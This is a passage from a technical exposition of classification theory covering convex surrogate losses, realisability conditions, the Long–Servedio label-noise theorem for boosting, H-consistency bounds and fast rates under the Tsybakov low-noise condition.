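Zero-error realisability implies classifier realisability, because if some classifier in F makes no mistakes, the Bayes risk is zero and that classifier attains it. The converse fails when there is label noise.

For a calibrated loss, surrogate realisability implies classifier realisability. If f attains R_φ*, the right-hand side of the ψ-inequality is zero, so f has the Bayes risk. If functions in F approach R_φ* and none attains it, their risks approach R*, but possibly no function in F reaches it.

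The six points show that classifier realisability does not imply surrogate realisability. With clean labels, they also show that zero-error realisability does not imply surrogate realisability for the squared loss. Zero-error realisability is enough for the hinge, logistic and exponential losses if every function in F can be multiplied by any positive constant and stay in F, because scaling up a perfect classifier drives its loss to zero. A limit on the weights can prevent this scaling. At γ = 0.05, a hinge loss of zero requires a weight vector of length at least 20.

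Surrogate realisability requires F to contain, or come arbitrarily close to, the function that gives each input its best score, and that function depends on the loss.

| Loss | Best score at x | η = 0.6 | η = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 2η − 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Exponential | ½ ln(η/(1 − η)) | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| Logistic | ln(η/(1 − η)) | 0.41 | 2.20 |
| Hinge | 1 if η > 1/2, −1 if η < 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

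The step that Zhang and colleagues take is closest to justified for the hinge loss. If "the Bayes classifier is in F" means that F contains the function whose values are exactly +1 and −1, then surrogate realisability follows whatever the noise. Decision trees with leaf values of ±1 can satisfy this condition. But a scoring function with the right signs is not enough, as f(x) = x₁ shows in the example. For the logistic loss, F must contain the log-odds. The ±1-valued Bayes classifier does not suffice, because at η = 0.9 the best score is 2.20, not 1.

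The hinge condition is not easier to satisfy for every class. Linear functions rarely take only the values 1 and −1, but they may well describe the log-odds. If we keep the six inputs with γ = 0.05 but change the noise so that the log-odds of the label are 2.2 · x₁, then η is still 0.9 at (1, 0) but only 0.527 at the puller and the penalisers. Logistic regression now satisfies its own version of surrogate realisability and approaches the Bayes risk of 0.379. The hinge loss again leads to w = (1, 3.8), with an error rate of 0.407. The difference is small because the two labels are almost equally likely at the misclassified inputs, but more data does not remove it.

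Some authors do state the stronger condition. Ben-David and colleagues point out that an earlier argument, that the hinge and logistic losses have better rates than the squared loss, needs either very rich classes or a class containing the Bayes-optimal predictor "under surrogate loss". Kitagawa and colleagues describe the usual assumption, which they call correct specification, as requiring only that F contain a classifier with the lowest possible classification risk. This wording is too weak for linear classes, for the reasons above. Their own theory allows for the difficulty, and they warn that restricting the functional form can make even the hinge loss inconsistent.

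### Long and Servedio's theorem

Long and Servedio studied boosting, which combines many simple classifiers into a weighted vote. A boosting algorithm such as AdaBoost adjusts one weight at a time to reduce a total loss. Long and Servedio call a loss a convex potential if it is convex, nonincreasing and continuously differentiable, has a negative slope at zero, and tends to zero as the margin grows. The exponential and logistic losses qualify. The squared loss doesn't because it rises beyond a margin of 1, and the hinge loss doesn't because it has a kink.

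They prove that for every convex potential and every noise rate strictly between 0 and 1/2, there is a γ below 1/6 at which the classifier that minimises the potential misclassifies two of the four original examples. The algorithm combines only two simple classifiers, the coordinates x₁ and x₂, and without noise it would learn the same data easily. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) restates the result for any learner that minimises such a potential over weight vectors, so the failure does not depend on boosting.

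The theorem's data set is chosen to suit the potential and the noise rate, so the theorem does not imply that AdaBoost fails on a typical data set with 10% label noise. To see whether the problem extends beyond two real-valued features, Long and Servedio generated 100 data sets of 4,000 examples with 21 binary features and flipped 10% of the labels. A majority vote over the features classified every example correctly before the flips. After 100 rounds of boosting, the average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost, which uses the logistic loss, and 27% for MadaBoost, whose loss grows only linearly for negative margins. Like the theorem's data set, these were built to contain pullers and penalisers.

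Stopping boosting early, a common remedy, does not help. On the six points with the squared loss, an algorithm that adjusts w₁ first would have the right classifier after one step and lose it after the second. But Long and Servedio prevent stopping at the right classifier by rotating the data so that the first step already leads to the bad minimiser.

The other remedy is to limit the sum of the absolute weights. The data here are different, with a positive example at (2γ, −γ) slightly more common than another at (−γ, 2γ). If γ is small compared with the limit, all scores are close to zero, where the loss is nearly a straight line. Enlarging a margin that is already positive then reduces the loss about as much as correcting a mistake, so the learner puts all its weight on x₁ and misclassifies the second example. The same calculation works with clean labels, so the failure in this part of the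 theorem comes from weights too small for the data and does not depend on noise.

The theorem is consistent with earlier proofs that boosting approaches the Bayes risk under suitable conditions. Long and Servedio explain that those proofs typically require some linear combination of the simple classifiers to have a potential as low as that of any function, which is surrogate realisability. They describe the learner as choosing between "many 'cheap' errors and few 'expensive' ones", where expensive errors add more to the potential. If any function is allowed, the learner can give every input the same low confidence, so that every error adds the same small amount. On the six points, a linear function cannot be equally confident about (1, 0) and (γ, −γ), so a flipped label at (1, 0) adds far more to the potential than one at (γ, −γ).

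### Is the loss or the class at fault?

The theorem encouraged work on non-convex losses, and many later papers cited it as proof that convex losses cannot tolerate label noise. *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) was more careful and said it was unclear whether the lack of robustness came from the loss, the algorithm or their combination.

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, argue that the failure comes from the linear class. On Long and Servedio's data, minimising a proper loss, such as the logistic loss or a version of the squared loss, produces a classifier no better than a coin toss. This seems paradoxical because a loss is proper when the true label probability minimises its expected value at each input, so minimising it should recover the Bayes classifier. Letting the loss treat the two labels differently does not help, and with enough noise, minimising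 some asymmetric losses produces a classifier that misclassifies three of the four examples.

They then change the hypothesis class and keep everything else the same. Their boosting algorithm, ModaBoost, has the same general scheme as the algorithms in the theorem but can also build decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers and several other models. It fails on the data when it learns linear functions, but with the same loss it reaches the Bayes prediction at any noise rate below 1/2 when it learns a tree or a nearest-neighbour rule. In their experiments with four losses, the trees and nearest-neighbour rules were right throughout, while the accuracy of the linear classifiers dropped to 50% once γ was small enough, and the drop began at larger γ when there was more noise.

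Trees succeed easily on the original data because all four examples have the true label +1, so a tree with no splits is already the Bayes classifier. A linear function with an intercept could also make this constant prediction. With the mirror images added, a constant prediction is no longer enough, but a tree that splits once, at x₁ = 0, can give a constant score to each side. Since η is also constant on each side, trees still satisfy surrogate realisability for every calibrated loss. The linear class would too if the sign of x₁ were added as a third feature.

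The published version, *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (2023), says in its abstract that "Losses or algorithms are neither to blame". The discussion in the 2022 version is more moderate and says that blaming the model alone would also go too far. The moderate position is better supported, because surrogate realisability is a relation between the class, the loss and the distribution. One can restore it by changing the class, or by keeping the linear class and changing the loss. Manwani and Sastry proved that minimising the 0-1 loss over any class tolerates uniform label noise, and on the six points this minimisation finds the sign of x₁, though the difficulty is again computational.

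Mansour and colleagues are right that the citing papers dropped an important condition. Of the dozens they collected, only one, by the boosting researcher Robert Schapire, mentions that the simple classifiers might not be rich enough. Long and Servedio's theorem still matters to anyone who needs a linear classifier, for example for interpretability. Mansour and colleagues accept that such a user may have to change the loss, perhaps even to a non-convex one.

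## A class that does not contain the Bayes classifier: what can still be guaranteed

If no function in F has the same signs as the Bayes classifier, a learner can still aim to match the best classifier in F. Minimising a convex surrogate does not always achieve this, even with unlimited data. Ben-David and colleagues give an example in which the best linear rule errs on 10% of inputs and the linear rule with the lowest hinge risk errs on 90%. Weaker guarantees hold if most inputs lie far from the boundary, or if the class grows with the sample size.

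### A few distant points reverse the rule

The example has four inputs on a line, at −1, −M, M and 1, where M is small. The two inputs near zero have total probability 1 − ν, and their labels have the same sign as x. The two distant inputs have total probability ν, and their labels have the opposite sign. There is no label noise, so the Bayes risk is zero. The Bayes classifier changes sign three times between −1 and 1, so no linear function f(x) = wx + c can match it, because a linear function changes sign at most once. The best linear rule is the sign of x, which is wrong with probability ν.

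By symmetry the best intercept is zero, so the hinge risk to minimise is

ν max(0, 1 + w) + (1 − ν) max(0, 1 − Mw)

Let ν = 0.1 and M = 0.01. As w rises from zero, the first term grows at a rate of 0.1 and the second shrinks at a rate of only 0.009, because the near inputs are so close to zero that w barely affects their scores. The learner therefore makes w negative. The minimum is at w = −1, where the distant inputs have no loss and the near ones have a loss of 1.01. The hinge risk there is 0.909, compared with 1.091 for the correct rule f(x) = x, but the error rate is 90%.

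The problem may not appear in a small sample. With ten examples, there is a 35% chance that none comes from the distant inputs, and a learner that sees only the near ones will usually find the right rule. With 100 examples, the chance of seeing no distant inputs is about 0.003%.

Other losses fail in the same way. For a convex calibrated loss φ, the surrogate risk is νφ(−w) + (1 − ν)φ(Mw), and its slope at w = 0 is

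−φ′(0) · (ν − (1 − ν)M)

Since φ′(0) is negative, this slope is positive whenever M is below ν/(1 − ν), which is 0.11 here. By convexity, the minimum is then at a negative w. The minimising w is −0.91 for the squared loss, −2.4 for the exponential and −3.0 for the logistic, and all three resulting classifiers err on the same 90% of inputs.

Reducing ν, and M with it, widens the gap between the two error rates. At ν = 0.001 and M = 0.0005, the best linear rule errs on 0.1% of inputs and the surrogate minimiser on 99.9%. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that, for every convex loss and every ν above zero, the existence of a linear rule with error at most ν gives no guarantee about the surrogate minimiser's error.

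### A guarantee from margins

Misclassifying the near inputs adds little to the surrogate loss because they lie so close to the boundary. Ben-David and colleagues therefore make a stronger assumption, that some linear rule with |w| ≤ B has a margin below 1 on at most a fraction ν of examples, which they call the margin error. With inputs of length at most 1, this rule classifies all other examples correctly and at a distance of at least 1/B from its boundary.

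Under this assumption, the hinge minimiser has an error rate of at most (B + 1)ν. The hinge loss is at least 1 on every mistake, so the minimiser's error rate is at most its hinge risk, which is at most the hinge risk of the assumed rule. That rule has zero hinge loss on examples with a margin of 1 or more, and at most B + 1 on the rest if its scores lie between −B and B. The argument uses no other property of linear functions, so it holds for any class whose scores stay in that range.

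In the opening example, B is 1/M = 100 and the bound is 10.1, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. If the near inputs are at ±0.2 instead, then M = 0.2, B is 5 and the bound is 0.6. The hinge minimiser then has w = 5 and an error rate of 0.1, the lowest any linear rule can achieve. With ν = 0.1, the bound drops below 1 exactly when M exceeds 0.11, the same threshold at which the example stops making the hinge minimiser fail.

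The published proposition limits |w| but not the intercept, and in that form it is not quite right. Suppose 45% of the examples are at x = 1 with label +1, 50% at x = 0.8 with label −1, and 5% at x = −1 with label +1. The rule 10x − 9 has a margin below 1 only on the last 5%, so with B = 10 the proposition says that every minimiser of the hinge risk errs on at most 55% of examples. Since y and yx both average to zero and the hinge loss is never less than 1 − y f(x), no linear function has a hinge risk below 1. The rule 10x − 9 attains this minimum, but so does 0.47 − 0.53x, which errs on 95% of examples. The proposition fails because an intercept can move scores outside the range from −B to B. Replacing B + 1 with 2B repairs the bound.

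Choosing another convex loss can't improve the guarantee much. Ben-David and colleagues prove that for every convex loss there is a distribution on which the minimiser's error rate is at least the smaller of (B + 1)ν/2 and 1/2. The hinge loss's guarantee is therefore within a factor of two of the best possible for any convex loss when scores stay between −B and B.

For calibrated losses, a variant of the opening example nearly doubles this lower bound when B is large. The distant inputs keep probability ν, the near ones get a smaller probability δ, and the remaining probability is on a second axis, at (0, 1) with label +1 and (0, −1) with label −1. The weights (1/M, 1) have a margin of 1 on everything except the distant inputs, so B is only slightly more than 1/M. The learner can choose its two weights separately, and by the same calculation as before, it makes the first negative whenever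 δM is below ν and so misclassifies the near inputs. The error rate δ can therefore be almost Bν. At B = 10 and ν = 0.01, every convex calibrated loss can lead to an error rate of 9.9%, compared with the hinge guarantee of 11%.

Some losses are much worse than this when B is large. The squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m)², can be as large as (B + 1)² on a single example, so the same argument guarantees only (B + 1)²ν. Ben-David and colleagues show that this quadratic growth is unavoidable by proving a lower bound of ν(B − 1)²/128 (or 1/8 if that is smaller), and they say the ordinary squared loss behaves similarly. The lower bound grows exponentially in B for the exponential loss and linearly for the logistic and hinge losses.

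With B = 1,000 and ν = 0.00001, the hinge minimiser errs at most 2% of the time, even with an intercept, while on some distribution the squared-hinge minimiser errs at least 7.8% of the time. Because the squared-hinge lower bound is divided by 128, it exceeds the hinge upper bound only when B is above roughly 260. For smaller B, the results do not show that the hinge loss is safer.

Finite samples add an estimation error. Ben-David and colleagues bound the expected error rate of a hinge-trained classifier by

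2(B + 1)ν + O(B²/n)

The second term falls like 1/n, but the first does not fall as n grows and can be many times the error rate of the best linear rule. The paper argues that the squared loss cannot make up for its larger first term by learning faster, because in high dimensions its estimation error can also be of order B²/n.

A learner that may return a nonlinear classifier can do slightly better. Ben-David and colleagues cite a randomised algorithm by Long and Servedio that reduces the factor from B to about B/log B. Whether an efficient algorithm can match this with a linear classifier was an open question when they wrote.

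### Measuring against the class instead of all functions

The ψ-inequality compares the surrogate risk of f with R_φ*, the minimum over all measurable functions. A more recent theory replaces R_φ* with a benchmark that depends on F. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, collects results he had developed with Pranjal Awasthi, Anqi Mao and Mehryar Mohri since 2022. They call these results H-consistency bounds, writing H for the class F.

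Let C_φ(f, x) be the expected surrogate loss of f at the input x. The minimisability gap of F is

G_φ = inf_F R_φ − E[inf_F C_φ(f, X)]

The first term is the lowest risk that a single function in F can achieve. The second allows a different function from F at every input, so it is never larger. The gap measures the cost of having to use one function everywhere. Writing G for the same quantity with the 0-1 loss, an H-consistency bound has the form

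R(f) − inf_F R + G ≤ Γ(R_φ(f) − inf_F R_φ + G_φ)

for every f in F and every distribution, where Γ is a nondecreasing concave function that depends on the loss and the class.

Mao and colleagues explain why the bound must include the gaps. Suppose it holds, with the same function Γ, for every distribution concentrated on a single input. Both gaps are zero in this case because there is only one input to fit. Averaging these one-input bounds over X and applying Jensen's inequality extends the bound to a general distribution. The average of C_φ(f, X) − inf_F C_φ(·, X) is the surrogate estimation error plus the surrogate gap, and the same holds for the 0-1 loss.

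If F can give each input any real score, the best Γ is the inverse of the ψ-transform, which is Γ(t) = t for the hinge loss. The surrogate gap therefore adds to the bound even when the surrogate estimation error is zero.

In the opening example, every input has a fixed label, and for each input some linear function gives a score of at least 1 with the right sign. The best hinge loss at each input separately is therefore zero, so G_φ equals the full minimum hinge risk, 0.909. The 0-1 gap is 0.1. The bound on the hinge minimiser's classification estimation error is therefore 0.909 − 0.1 = 0.809. The true value is 0.8, so the bound is nearly exact, but it is too large to guarantee a good classifier.

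A bound with no gaps would be much more useful, because the classification estimation error would go to zero whenever the surrogate estimation error did. Zhong uses this form to argue that H-consistency bounds are better than the ψ-inequality, since the excess classification risk would then depend only on the 0-1 approximation error, which is 0.1 here. The opening example rules out such a bound for linear functions, and Zhong acknowledges the problem in a later chapter of the thesis, citing Ben-David and colleagues.

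### What the gap adds to the ψ-inequality

If F can predict either label at each input, the best 0-1 loss there is min(η(x), 1 − η(x)), the same as for all functions. As Mao and colleagues note, G is then exactly the approximation error inf_F R − R*. The left-hand side of the bound becomes R(f) − R*, the ordinary excess risk, and the bound reads

R(f) − R* ≤ Γ(R_φ(f) − inf_F R_φ + G_φ)

The ψ-inequality uses the surrogate approximation error, inf_F R_φ − R_φ*, where the H-consistency bound uses G_φ. These are equal if F can give each input any real score, as linear functions with unrestricted weights and intercept can. For such classes, and for the margin losses considered here, the H-consistency bound with the best Γ is the ψ-inequality in different notation.

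The bounds differ when F limits the size of the scores. Suppose F contains every function with scores between −1/2 and 1/2, and the labels have no noise. The lowest hinge risk in F is 1/2 and R_φ* is zero, so the ψ-inequality allows an excess classification risk of 1/2 however much data the learner has. A single function in F gives every input its best available score, so the gap is zero. A wrong sign raises the expected hinge loss by at least half as much as it raises the error probability, so Γ(t) = 2t. The excess classification risk is therefore at most twice the surrogate estimation error, and it falls to zero with more data.

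A zero gap is therefore a weaker condition than surrogate realisability, but it is still enough for the learner to approach the Bayes risk. Zhong shows that the gap is zero and the minimum is attained exactly when a single function in F achieves, at almost every input, the lowest expected surrogate loss of any score that F allows there. For the logistic loss with clean labels and scores between −Λ and Λ, this function must equal Λ on all positive inputs and −Λ on all negative ones. A linear function passed through a steep sigmoid comes close to this if a flat boundary separates the labels. Zhong also expects small gaps for complex neural networks.

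Limiting the scores can also make Γ larger, which weakens the bound. For linear functions with an intercept of size at most K, Zhong obtains Γ(t) = t/min(K, 1) for the hinge loss. At x = 0 the weights have no effect, so scores there cannot exceed K in absolute value, and a wrong sign adds little to the loss if K is small. At K = 0.1, the surrogate terms in the bound are multiplied by ten. Without an intercept, no bound of this kind can hold for every distribution.

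For a class that does not contain the Bayes classifier, the gap is usually nonzero, and the learner does not know its size. Zhong describes it as a property of the class and the distribution "that we cannot hope to estimate or minimize". More training data does not reduce it, and computing it with noisy labels requires η. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) uses the same framework to analyse new losses. It calls an H-consistency bound strictly stronger than the older guarantee of Bayes-consistency, which applies only to the class of all measurable functions. The bound includes that guarantee as a special case, but for a fixed class with a large gap, it does not guarantee that minimising the surrogate will find a good classifier.

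### Letting the class grow

The other classical answer is to enlarge F as the sample grows, so that the approximation error also falls to zero. The risk can then approach the Bayes risk, not just the best risk in a fixed class. But enlarging F raises the estimation error, so the class must not grow too quickly.

Suppose the inputs are spread uniformly over a unit square, and the Bayes classifier predicts +1 above a curve that rises from left to right and −1 below it. The learner divides the square into a k × k grid of equal cells and gives each cell one score between −1 and 1. For any k, the class of functions the learner can choose from contains the Bayes classifier only if the curve follows the cell edges.

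A rising curve passes through fewer than 2k of the k² cells. In every other cell, the class contains the best hinge score. In a cell that the curve crosses, a score of zero has an excess hinge loss of at most 1. The surrogate approximation error is therefore below 2/k. The random-signs argument applies to each cell separately and gives a Rademacher complexity of at most k/√n, so the expected estimation error is at most 2k/√n. Since the hinge loss has ψ(θ) = θ, the expected excess classification risk is at most

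2/k + 2k/√n

The two terms are equal at k = n^(1/4), where the bound is 4n^(-1/4). The table compares this choice of k, rounded to a whole number, with two fixed grids.

| n | k = 10 | k = 100 | k ≈ n^(1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 2.02 | 0.40 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.004 |

For each fixed grid, the estimation error falls at least as fast as n^(-1/2), but the total bound levels off at 2/k. With the growing grid, the bound keeps falling at the slower rate of n^(-1/4). These are upper bounds, so the learner may do better, especially if the labels are clean.

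The trade-off gets worse in higher dimensions. With d features there are k^d cells, and a reasonably smooth boundary crosses about k^(d−1) of them, so the approximation error is still of order 1/k. But the estimation error is of order √(k^d/n). Balancing the two gives a rate of n^(−1/(d+2)). With ten features this is n^(−1/12), and halving the bound takes 4,096 times as much data.

Kernel support vector machines control the size of the class more gradually. They minimise the average hinge loss plus λ|f|², where |f| is the norm of f in a space determined by the kernel. A smaller λ allows functions with a larger norm, so reducing λ as n grows has the same effect as enlarging F. *Statistical Learning Theory for Distributional Classification* (Fiedler, 2026) analyses this method for inputs that are probability distributions, such as the distribution of a patient's biomarker, which doctors observe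 only through repeated measurements.

Let A(λ) be the lowest value of R_φ(f) + λ|f|² minus the lowest surrogate risk in the space. Fiedler assumes that the space as a whole can approach R_φ*, and that A(λ) is at most a constant times λ^β for some β between 0 and 1. If the number of measurements per input grows fast enough, the main terms in his bound on the excess surrogate risk are of order

λ^β + ln n/(nλ)

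Setting λ = n^(−1/(β+1)) makes both terms of order n^(−β/(β+1)), apart from the logarithm. At β = 1/2 the rate is about n^(-1/3), so halving the bound takes roughly eight times as much data. If some function f* in the space attains R_φ* (surrogate realisability), then A(λ) is at most λ|f*|², so we can take β = 1 and recover the familiar rate of about n^(-1/2). The rate is slower if functions in the space can approach R_φ* only by letting their norms grow.

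Guaranteeing a rate requires some assumption like this, because for any method there are distributions on which the excess risk falls arbitrarily slowly. Without one, growing the class guarantees convergence to the Bayes risk but no particular rate. Ben-David and colleagues make the same criticism of results based on calibration and growing classes, which typically describe only the limit unless they make strong assumptions about the distribution.

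Fiedler concedes that the assumption on A(λ) is hard to interpret, and proposes a geometric one for Gaussian kernels that would give a rate of up to n^(-1/2). As printed, this geometric assumption can hold only if both labels are equally likely at almost every input, which excludes every distribution worth learning. It requires an average of |2η(x) − 1|, weighted by one minus twice a Gaussian integral, to tend to zero as a scale parameter t does. But the integral also tends to zero, so the weights tend to 1 and the average tends to E|2η(X) − 1|, which is zero only when the labels are equally likely in this way.

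## Low label noise and curved losses: rates between n^(-1/2) and 1/n

No learner can converge faster than n^(-1/2) on every distribution, but in the distributions that force this rate, the two labels are almost equally likely given the input. If few inputs are that ambiguous, classification error can approach the Bayes risk at any rate between n^(-1/2) and 1/n. At n = 10,000 these two rates differ by a factor of 100. The proofs of the faster rates replace uniform convergence with an argument about the functions close to the best one in F.

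### Why uniform convergence is too pessimistic

Suppose every example has the same input, F contains all constant scores c between −1 and 1, and the loss is the squared loss. The best score is θ = 2η − 1, and the excess risk of c is (c − θ)². Let Ȳ be the average label in the sample. The true excess risk of c then differs from its sample average by

2(c − θ)(Ȳ − θ)

With 10,000 examples, Ȳ typically differs from θ by about 0.01 or less. The gap between true and sample values is then about 0.02 for a score at distance 1 from θ, but only 0.0002 for a score at distance 0.01. Uniform convergence allows for a gap of at least 0.02 at every score, even those near θ.

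This allowance is much larger than necessary. A score at distance 1 has an excess risk of 1, so a gap of 0.02 cannot make it look better than θ. The learner can prefer c to θ only if the gap is at least as large as the excess risk, so |c − θ| must be at most 0.02 and the excess risk at most 0.0004. The learner actually chooses c = Ȳ, with an excess risk of about 0.0001. Both excess risks are of order 1/n, whereas uniform convergence gives n^(-1/2), the wrong rate Bartlett and colleagues warned of.

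The sample average of even one function fluctuates by about its standard deviation divided by √n, so a sharper inequality for the whole class would not improve the rate. A better bound has to leave out the functions with large variance.

### From a variance bound to a rate

Let f_F be the function in F with the lowest risk, and let g be the excess loss of f, meaning its loss on an example minus the loss of f_F. The mean of g is the estimation error of f, which we call r. The argument for fast rates assumes that

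E[g²] ≤ K r^β

for every f in F, where K is a constant and β is between 0 and 1. This is often called a Bernstein condition, after the inequality that uses it. Functions that are nearly as good as f_F must then have nearly the same losses as f_F, unless β is 0.

Bernstein's inequality refines Hoeffding's by using the variance of a quantity as well as its range. For one fixed function, except with probability e^(−x), the true mean of g exceeds its sample average by at most

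√(2K r^β x/n) + a term of order x/n

The sample average of g is at most zero for f̂, because f̂ minimises the training loss and f_F is one of its competitors. If the inequality applied to f̂, its estimation error r would therefore be at most the expression above. Ignoring the smaller term and solving for r gives

r ≤ (2Kx/n)^(1/(2−β))

The rate is n^(-1/2) for β = 0 and 1/n for β = 1.

Since f̂ depends on the sample, the proof needs a version of Bernstein's inequality that holds for many functions at once, which Michel Talagrand supplied. Bartlett and colleagues apply it only to the functions whose estimation error is exactly r, which is enough if F and the loss are convex. Suppose the estimation error of f̂ were larger than r. Then some function on the line segment between f_F and f̂ would have estimation error exactly r, and by convexity its average excess loss on the sample would be at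 most zero, like that of f̂. Ruling out such functions at one value of r therefore rules out any larger estimation error for f̂.

Let ξ(r) be the expected largest gap between true and sample-average excess loss among the functions with estimation error r. When ξ(r) is well below r, probably none of these functions has a sample-average loss as low as f_F's. Up to constants, the bound on the estimation error is the fixed point of ξ, the value of r at which ξ(r) = r.

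For linear functions of d features and the squared loss, ξ(r) is of order √(dr/n), so the fixed point is of order d/n. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, d/n is 0.001. Without the factor r, the same expression is √(d/n), or about 0.03.

Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2004), in *Local Rademacher Complexities*, show how to estimate the fixed point from the sample. For kernel methods with a suitably curved loss, it is at most a constant times the smallest value, over whole numbers h, of

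h/n + √((λ_{h+1} + … + λ_n)/n)

Here λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix divided by n, in decreasing order. Setting h = 0 gives the usual n^(-1/2) rate. If the eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, then at n = 10,000 the expression is 0.01 for h = 0 but 0.0013 for h = 10. For this method, such a kernel therefore has about ten effective dimensions.

The constants are large. For d linear features and squared losses between 0 and 1, the main term in their bound is about 705 d/n. With d = 10, this exceeds 1/√n until n reaches 50 million. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson attribute the 705 to a shortcut in the proof and say that a more careful argument would give 7, which would move the crossover to about 5,000 examples.

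The fixed point can also be larger than the error it bounds. Among functions with estimation error r, the lowest average excess loss on the sample is about r − ξ(r), so the minimiser should be found where ξ(r) − r is largest. In *Empirical minimization*, Bartlett and Mendelson (2005) prove a direct bound of this form and show that it is essentially sharp. In the squared-loss example, replacing the expectation in ξ with the actual gap gives 2√r · |Ȳ − θ|. The fixed point is then 4(Ȳ − θ)², but the gap minus r is largest at r = (Ȳ − θ)², which is the excess risk of f̂. They also construct a class for which the fixed-point bound stays at 1/4 while the direct bound falls like 1/n.

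### Curvature gives fast surrogate rates without realisability

For surrogate risk, the variance bound can come from the curvature of the loss. Suppose F is convex, so that it contains the midpoint of f and f_F. If the loss is curved, the midpoint's surrogate risk is lower than the average of the risks of f and f_F by an amount that grows with the distance between them. But the midpoint cannot have a lower risk than f_F, so the risk of f must exceed that of f_F by at least twice this amount.

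For the squared loss, the amount is a quarter of the mean squared distance between the functions, so

E[(f − f_F)²] ≤ 2r

If the loss has Lipschitz constant L, then E[g²] is at most L² times the mean squared distance, and so at most 2L²r. This is the variance bound with β = 1.

The argument does not assume realisability, because it compares f̂ only with the best function in F. A fast surrogate rate therefore does not guarantee good classification. On the six points where least squares fails, its excess squared risk over the best function in F falls like 1/n, while its error rate approaches 0.5.

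The class must be convex. Mendelson's example, with two functions and a target almost halfway between them, also uses the squared loss, but its rate is n^(-1/2) because F does not contain the midpoint.

K depends on how curved the loss is. For scores between −B and B, this argument gives K = 8(B + 1)² for the squared loss, about 4e^B for the logistic loss when B is large, and 4e^(3B) for the exponential loss. At B = 10 these are 968, about 88,000 and 43 trillion. With n = 10,000 and a 5% chance of failure, the term 2Kx/n alone is about 53 for the logistic loss, while the whole uniform-convergence bound is 0.47. The logistic loss is almost straight at scores near 10 or −10, so its fast rate becomes useful only with much larger samples or smaller scores.

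### Low noise gives fast rates for the 0-1 loss

The 0-1 loss has no curvature, so its variance bound has to come from the distribution. Mammen and Tsybakov introduced the usual condition in 1999. In one common form, it requires constants c and q such that

P(|2η(X) − 1| ≤ t) ≤ c t^q for every t > 0

A larger q means that fewer inputs have η close to 1/2. The noise exponent is α = q/(1 + q). At α = 0 the condition does not restrict η, and at α = 1, the limit as q → ∞, η stays at least a fixed distance from 1/2.

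Suppose X is uniform on the interval from −1 to 1 and 2η(x) − 1 = x. Then |2η(X) − 1| is at most t with probability t, so q = 1 and α = 1/2. If 2η(x) − 1 is x³ instead, η stays near 1/2 over a wider range and α is 1/4. If η jumps from 0.4 to 0.6 at zero, α is 1.

An equivalent condition limits how often a classifier f with small excess risk can disagree with the Bayes classifier f*:

P(f ≠ f*) ≤ c′ (R(f) − R*)^α

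In the example with 2η(x) − 1 = x, a classifier that disagrees with f* on a set of probability t has the smallest excess risk when that set is the interval from −t to t. The excess risk is then t²/2. The probability of disagreement is therefore at most √2 times the square root of the excess risk, which agrees with α = 1/2.

Let g now be the 0-1 loss of f minus that of f*. It is 1 or −1 where the two classifiers disagree and 0 elsewhere, so E[g²] = P(f ≠ f*), and the condition above is the variance bound with β = α. For classes of finite VC dimension, minimising training mistakes gives a rate of n^(−1/(2−α)), up to logarithms. At α = 1 the rate is log n/n, which Bartlett and colleagues call surprisingly fast when the Bayes risk is above zero.

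The proof uses classifier realisability when it assumes that the sample average of g is at most zero for f̂, meaning that f̂ makes no more training mistakes than f*. Only the presence of f* in F guarantees this. One could compare f̂ with the best classifier in F instead, but the noise condition does not limit how often those two disagree.

For example, suppose there are two inputs, a and b, whose labels are always +1. F contains one classifier that is wrong only on a and another that is wrong only on b. If a has probability 1/2 − ε and b has probability 1/2 + ε, the classifier that is wrong on a has the lower risk, by 2ε. As in Mendelson's example, the learner's choice depends on which input is more common in the sample, so the worst-case estimation error is of order n^(-1/2). There is no label noise, so α = 1, but f* is not in F.

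Bartlett and colleagues exclude inputs with η exactly equal to 1/2 from their noise condition, which therefore puts no limit on the probability of such inputs. Suppose input a has probability 1 − λ and η(a) = 1/2, while input b has probability λ and its label is always +1. If F contains only the two constant classifiers, the one that predicts +1 is a Bayes classifier, and its risk is lower by λ. But the learner has to identify it from the overall majority label, and +1 has overall probability only 1/2 + λ/2. At λ = 1/√n the learner often chooses wrongly, so the rate is again n^(-1/2). The form of the condition given above excludes this case because it also limits the probability that η equals 1/2.

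Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Beyond Tsybakov*, weaken the condition in another way. They count an ambiguous input only if some classifier in F gets it wrong, and require

P(f(X) ≠ f*(X) and |2η(X) − 1| ≤ t) ≤ c t^q

for each f in F, leaving out inputs where η is exactly 1/2. Suppose F contains the rules that predict +1 above a threshold between −1/2 and 1/2, and the correct threshold is zero. The label may then be almost random near x = 1 without affecting the condition, because every rule in F predicts +1 there.

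Mohri and Zhong prove that this weaker condition improves the bounds from surrogate to classification risk as much as the original did. For two classes, the change is modest, because the proof by Bartlett and colleagues already applies the noise condition only to the function being bounded. Mohri and Zhong state the weaker requirement explicitly and extend it to several classes. Their bounds still contain the minimisability gap, so low noise does not compensate for a hypothesis class that fits the surrogate badly.

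### Combining the two sources

For a curved surrogate, low noise also improves the conversion from surrogate risk to classification error. Consider the squared loss, for which ψ(θ) = θ², and let u be the excess classification risk and s the excess surrogate risk. Choose a threshold t and divide the inputs with wrong signs into two groups. Those with |2η − 1| below t add at most t · c′u^α to u, because the noise condition limits their probability. The others add at most s/t, because θ is at most θ²/t when θ is at least t. So

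u ≤ t c′ u^α + s/t

Setting t = u^(1−α)/(2c′) makes the first term u/2, and rearranging gives

u ≤ (4c′s)^(1/(2−α))

At α = 0 this bound is the usual square root, and at α = 1 it is the linear bound that Frank derives when η stays away from 1/2. In the example with 2η(x) − 1 = x, a surrogate excess of 0.000001 guarantees a classification excess of at most about 0.0003, compared with 0.001 from the square-root bound.

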